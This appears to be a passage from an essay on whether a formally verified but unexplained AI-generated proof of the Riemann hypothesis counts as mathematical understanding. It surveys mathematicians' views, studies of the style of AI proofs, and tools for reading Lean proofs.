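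People who only use a theorem need to know that it is true, but extending it usually requires knowing why. For most of history, the same written proof served both purposes, so mathematicians rarely had to say which mattered more.

### Objections to proofs that nobody can explain

De Toffoli and Duede, in *AI's Riemann "proof" is an empty triumph*, take the most demanding position. They argue that proofs have justified belief in theorems because people could understand and share them. A reader of such a proof can, in principle, check every step alone, and so doesn't have to take anyone's word for the result. They grant that readable proofs often contain gaps and small mistakes, and that formal proofs provide certainty more directly, but they want mathematicians to reconsider whether certainty is all they want from a proof.

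This is partly a dispute about the word "proof". One can refuse to call Alpöge's code a proof and still know that the Riemann hypothesis is true, just as most mathematicians know Fermat's Last Theorem is true without having followed Wiles's argument. The stronger part of the objection, which seems right, is that nobody yet understands why the hypothesis is true, as a proof normally allows. But a strict requirement of intelligibility would also exclude some human proofs, since probably nobody has read the whole proof of the classification of finite simple groups.

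Tanya Klowden and Terence Tao make a milder complaint in *Mathematical methods and human thought in the age of AI*, about "odorless" proofs that pass every check but teach the reader little. A good human proof usually comes with hints about why the author tried this approach, which step overcomes the main difficulty and whether the argument would work for other problems. Authors supply much of this information without trying, but an AI system rewarded only for formal correctness has no incentive to include it. In 2024, for example, Google DeepMind's AlphaProof produced formally verified solutions to Olympiad problems that contained redundant and inexplicable steps.

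Lehalle is more specific about what a Lean script leaves out. In a paper, mathematicians point out the proof's weak links, where a better argument would give a stronger theorem, and its strong ones, which other people could reuse. In the small theorem about squares, the step worth reusing is the pairing, which a reader wouldn't find in the expansion. These complaints concern a proof's value to other mathematicians, not its correctness.

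In *Mathematics in the age of AI*, an essay based on his July lecture at the International Congress of Mathematicians, Tao (2026) follows a problem through five stages: someone finds a proof, verifies it and explains it clearly, other mathematicians digest and accept it, and textbooks eventually present the result with its "right proof rather than its first proof". He expects AI to produce proofs faster than people can get them through the later stages. He therefore wants mathematicians to give less credit for being first and more for exposition, refereeing and the slow work of fitting a result into the rest of the subject.

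Tao also thinks a proof can be written too smoothly. Human authors tend to slow down or apologize at the steps they found hard, which shows readers where to concentrate. When he was much younger, Tao covered a 1991 paper by the analyst Jean Bourgain with frustrated notes, but he learned how Bourgain thought by struggling through such papers.

His rule of thumb is that authors who can't give a clear, expert-level talk on a result shouldn't publish it. "A proof that no human can properly explain should be viewed as incomplete," he writes, even if a computer has verified it. By "incomplete" he means that work remains, since he also says that a verified proof's correctness doesn't depend on its author's reputation or diligence. After Alpöge's announcement, Tao acknowledged the progress but said, "We've learned almost nothing mathematically from what they did," according to *An AI-yo moment for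 mathematics* in The New Indian Express.

The rule suits journals, which can ask an author to wait. If it had applied to the release of checked code, it would have kept the Riemann proof from the people who began to shorten and explain it within days of its release.

Brian Conrad's objection that Alpöge shouldn't have released a proof he did not fully understand is about the author's conduct. The Algorithmic Bridge's *AI Just Cracked the Hardest Problem in Mathematics. It Will Change Everything* reports a similar view from Andrew Granville of the Université de Montréal, who thought Alpöge should have prepared an intelligible exposition first. An author's understanding of an informal proof is part of the evidence that it is correct. A formal proof doesn't need that evidence, so the remaining complaint is that Alpöge left other people to explain the proof.

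That is a fair complaint, but his reply is partly persuasive. In Business Standard's *Riemann puzzle*, he says he didn't want a "slop writeup" attached to the problem and didn't think he could produce anything readable. A bad explanation could have been worse than none if readers had trusted it.

Alpöge did understand part of the argument. In the letter that Mowshowitz quotes, he says it descends from a method that Sergei Stepanov used on an easier problem related to the hypothesis. Stepanov needed to show that certain equations have few solutions, so he built a polynomial that has every solution as a repeated root. A polynomial of degree 100 has at most 100 roots, counting repeats, so if every solution is a root at least ten times, there are at most ten solutions. Whole numbers have no obvious counterpart to a repeated root, and Alpöge writes that Claude imitated one with a very long chain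 of constructions called theta lifts. This gives experts an idea of where to look, but it is far from an explanation.

Kevin Buzzard has promoted formal checking for years, and the Lean and Mathlib communities certified this proof by criteria from his blog. He also told The Register, "At the minute, we don't even know why the theorem is true" (quoted in McBurnett, 2026, *After the heroes*). This is consistent with his support for formal checking, because he takes it for granted that the theorem is true.

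Jordan Ellenberg of the University of Wisconsin–Madison sounds more sceptical in HeadTopics' *AIによるリーマン予想証明の可能性と人間的理解のジレンマ*, which reports interviews recorded before the announcement. He said that 20 billion tokens of Lean that nobody could read would not be a proof of the Riemann hypothesis for him. He was describing what would satisfy him and did not say the question would still be open.

### The case for accepting an ugly proof

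An ugly proof is enough for many people who use a theorem. Ken Ono, a mathematician at the University of Virginia and a founding member of Axiom, told the same interviewers that hundreds or thousands of papers assume the Riemann hypothesis. Once someone proves it, the conclusions of those papers will no longer depend on that assumption.

Prime testing is an example. The Miller–Rabin test uses randomly chosen numbers and has a tiny chance of error. In 1990 Eric Bach showed that, if the generalized Riemann hypothesis is true, the test always gives the right answer for a number n when it tries every value up to 2(ln n)², which is fewer than 4,300 values for a 20-digit number. Other methods already offered such a guarantee, but to use this one, people need to know only that the hypothesis is true.

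People can also study an ugly proof after accepting it. Leonardo de Moura, Lean's creator, expects researchers to divide a proof that nobody understands into parts and work through them one at a time. Because the proof has been checked, they don't risk spending months on a lemma that turns out to be false, as readers of an unchecked manuscript do.

The Riemann proof supports his expectation so far. At ten seconds a line, the original code would take about 24 years of full-time work to read, and the 76,000-line version about five weeks. WIRED Japan's *AIが数学界屈指の難問「リーマン予想」を証明。人間はその解読に苦闘している* quotes Abhishek Saha of Queen Mary University of London, who thought mathematicians could eventually reduce the proof to a readable text of under 10,000 pages, perhaps under 1,000. By 30 November, according to McBurnett, Michael Rubinstein had published a 265-page exposition that Claude, Codex and Gemini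 wrote at his direction. Jimmie Adriazola of Arizona State University had produced a 73-page account with Claude, which lists the steps still taken on trust.

These texts are informal proofs written largely by AI. Lean has not checked their prose, so it can mislead a reader about why the theorem is true, even when the reader is right to believe the theorem.

Daniel Litt distinguishes proofs that are badly explained from proofs so complicated that nobody could read them in a lifetime. The shorter versions suggest that bad explanation was a large part of the problem with Alpöge's code. Other results may never have a readable proof. In 2016 researchers used a computer to prove that any way of colouring each whole number from 1 to 7,825 red or blue makes some Pythagorean triple, such as 3, 4 and 5, all one colour. The proof took up about 200 terabytes, and there may be no short explanation of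 why the result is true.

Yu and Jia (2025), in *Truth Without Comprehension*, propose that every proof should have at least one condensed version that a given reader has the time and ability to check, and that stays close enough in meaning to the original. They acknowledge that there is no agreed measure of closeness and that some proofs may have no such version. Their principle is therefore more useful as a request to authors than as a test of whether to accept a theorem.

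Yu and Jia also describe an "accelerationist" view, which holds that understanding can come later, just as the rigorous foundations of calculus came more than a century after calculus itself. The comparison is weaker than it looks, because Alpöge's readers have a rigorous proof but lack the kind of explanatory ideas that early users of calculus had before their results were rigorously proved. Finding those ideas may be easier or harder than supplying the missing rigor was, and we can't tell which from the history of calculus.

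### Relying on a checker and relying on an expert

Someone who believes a theorem because Lean accepted it has a verdict without the reasons, as does someone who believes an expert. But they have to trust different things, and other people can test those things in different ways.

| Basis for belief | What the reader has to trust | How someone else can test it |
|---|---|---|
| An expert's word | The expert's skill, care and honesty | Ask another expert to read the proof |
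| A checker's acceptance | The program, the computer and the formal statement | Run it again, or run a different checker |
| Following the proof oneself | One's own skill and attention | Follow the proof as well |

A checker is more like a measuring instrument than a witness. It has no reputation to protect, and people can test it on proofs they know are false. However, most people who believe the Riemann hypothesis because Lean checked the proof have not run a checker. They rely on testimony, either Andrew Sutherland's report or the announcement by the two communities.

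Sutherland reported that particular programs had accepted a particular file, and anyone with a large enough computer can confirm this without knowing any number theory. An expert's report that a 940-page argument looks sound is a judgment that only another expert with months to spare can confirm. Even with a checked proof, readers need experts to tell them that Mathlib's definition of the zeta function is the right one.

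Yu and Jia object that trust in a checker raises an endless series of questions. The checker depends on a compiler, an operating system and a processor, all too complicated for a mathematician to inspect. In 1994, a flaw in Intel's Pentium chip caused errors in some divisions. But human readers depend on brains that nobody can inspect either, and people can at least repeat a machine check on different hardware with different software.

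An expert can answer questions about a proof and say which idea matters, but a checker can't. Emily Riehl, a mathematician at Johns Hopkins University, points out that a human proof has more evidence behind it than the paper contains, because its author can often supply a missing argument. She made the point in a forum thread that Buzzard (2025), in *Discussion*, opened with a slide from one of her talks. She wanted a deliberately higher standard for AI-generated proofs than for human ones. Timothy Chow objected that a proof's origin shouldn't matter once people have properly vetted it. Chow seems to be right if the question is whether a theorem is true, but origin matters more to someone who wants an explanation and needs an author to ask.

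Conrad had found the argument in Alessandro Masullo's manuscript credible and without major gaps. McBurnett reports that about ninety people and their coding agents then formalized it in Lean and found 293 statements that were false as printed. They also concluded that the whole argument depends on one step that is equivalent to the Riemann hypothesis. Unless Masullo can prove that step separately, his manuscript doesn't prove the hypothesis.

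McBurnett's account is a personal blog post. Some of the 293 statements may be misprints or mistranslations, and Masullo had said that the draft was not fit to submit. Even so, a specialist appears to have judged a readable argument too favourably, and formalization exposed the problem within ten days. An argument that experts can follow may be wrong, so readability is a poor substitute for checking.

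### How well AI proofs explain

Much of this dispute would disappear if AI systems wrote explanatory proofs. *AI has its own style in mathematical proving* compares AI and human proofs of all 465 propositions in Euclid's *Elements*. The researchers ran Claude Opus 4.6 three times and Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra once each. For each proposition, a model received the statement and the earlier results it could cite, but no human proof.

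They measured how similar two proofs were by dividing the number of citations the proofs shared by the number of distinct citations across both. If a human proof cites A, B and C and a model's proof cites B, C, D and E, they share two of five citations, which gives 0.4. On average, the three Opus runs scored about 0.68 against one another and 0.37 against the human proofs.

About 40% of the citations in the AI proofs went directly to definitions, postulates and common notions, compared with 13% in the human proofs. Where a human author would cite an established theorem, the models often rebuilt the argument from more basic facts. As in the expansion of n(n + 1)(n + 2)(n + 3) + 1, every step is justified, but the reader can't easily see which known idea makes the proof work.

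But the difference may be partly in how explicit the proofs are. About two-thirds of the Opus proofs followed the human argument but cited it in finer or coarser detail, for example by naming a postulate that the human text left unstated. A beginner might prefer the added detail. The researchers analysed citations and did not ask readers what they had learned from the proofs.

Petrov, Dekoninck and colleagues (2026), in *Not All Proofs Are Equal*, had AI models solve 382 competition problems and compared the writing in the solutions that passed a check for correctness. To measure wordiness, they asked another model to shorten each proof as much as possible without changing its logic, then divided the original length by the new one. Gemini 3.1 Pro's proofs were on average about 3.5 times as long as their shortened versions.

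The researchers also measured how much calculation a proof needed, how easy its ideas were to follow, how varied a model's solutions were and whether it could use a requested method. Most of these measures were only weakly related to how often a model solved the problems. Training a model to be correct more often therefore may not make its proofs easier to read. Changing the instructions could change the style, but it often reduced correctness moderately.

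An AI judge decided which of two proofs was simpler or needed less calculation, so these results don't show that people would find the preferred proofs easier. Petrov and colleagues also point out that for most of the measures, neither a higher nor a lower score is always better, since an expert may want a short proof and a student a longer one. Neither study tested whether readers of an AI proof could adapt its idea to a new problem, which would be a better test of explanation than length or citations.

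### Tools for reading formal proofs

Kambhamettu and colleagues did test readers in this way. Their tool has an AI system turn a written proof into a Lean proof with the same steps. It links the two, runs the Lean version on a number the reader chooses, and displays the values beside the text. One of their examples is the theorem that x² − 1 is never prime when x is greater than 2, which holds because x² − 1 = (x − 1)(x + 1). If the reader tries x = 2, the first factor is 1 and x² − 1 is 3, which is prime, and the tool marks the claims that fail.

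The 16 participants, all computer science students, used the tool for one pair of theorems and a chatbot for another. A graduate student graded most of their answers without knowing which they had used. Those answers averaged 2.59 out of 3 with the tool and 1.67 with the chatbot. One question asked how to generalize the theorem about four consecutive numbers. A typical participant who had used the tool saw that the number to add depends on the spacing, while a typical chatbot user assumed it was always 1. The tool did not help people put the steps of a proof back in order.

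The study used only four simple proofs, and the method depends on the Lean proof following the written one. In a further trial, the written proof that n² − 1 is a multiple of 8 for every odd n began by factoring n² − 1 as (n + 1)(n − 1). The AI system's Lean version substituted n = 2k + 1 instead, so the tool couldn't match the steps properly. A research proof would have many more places where such mismatches could occur.

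Readers of the Riemann proof already have a larger tool of this kind. Bartosz Naskręcki built an interactive atlas that links a map of the argument to individual lines of the Lean code, according to McBurnett. A reader who doubts a passage can go straight to the part that Lean checked. Nobody appears to have tested how much people learn from the atlas.

Records of how an AI system found a proof could also help. In the thread Buzzard opened, Eric Vergo suggested saving every failed attempt and change of strategy so that people could study them. Tao replied that in his work with AlphaEvolve, another Google DeepMind system, such records were in some ways more interesting than the final results. Chow warned that recording everything can make the argument hard to find, so someone would still have to select the useful parts. If the model is proprietary, the company has to release the records first.
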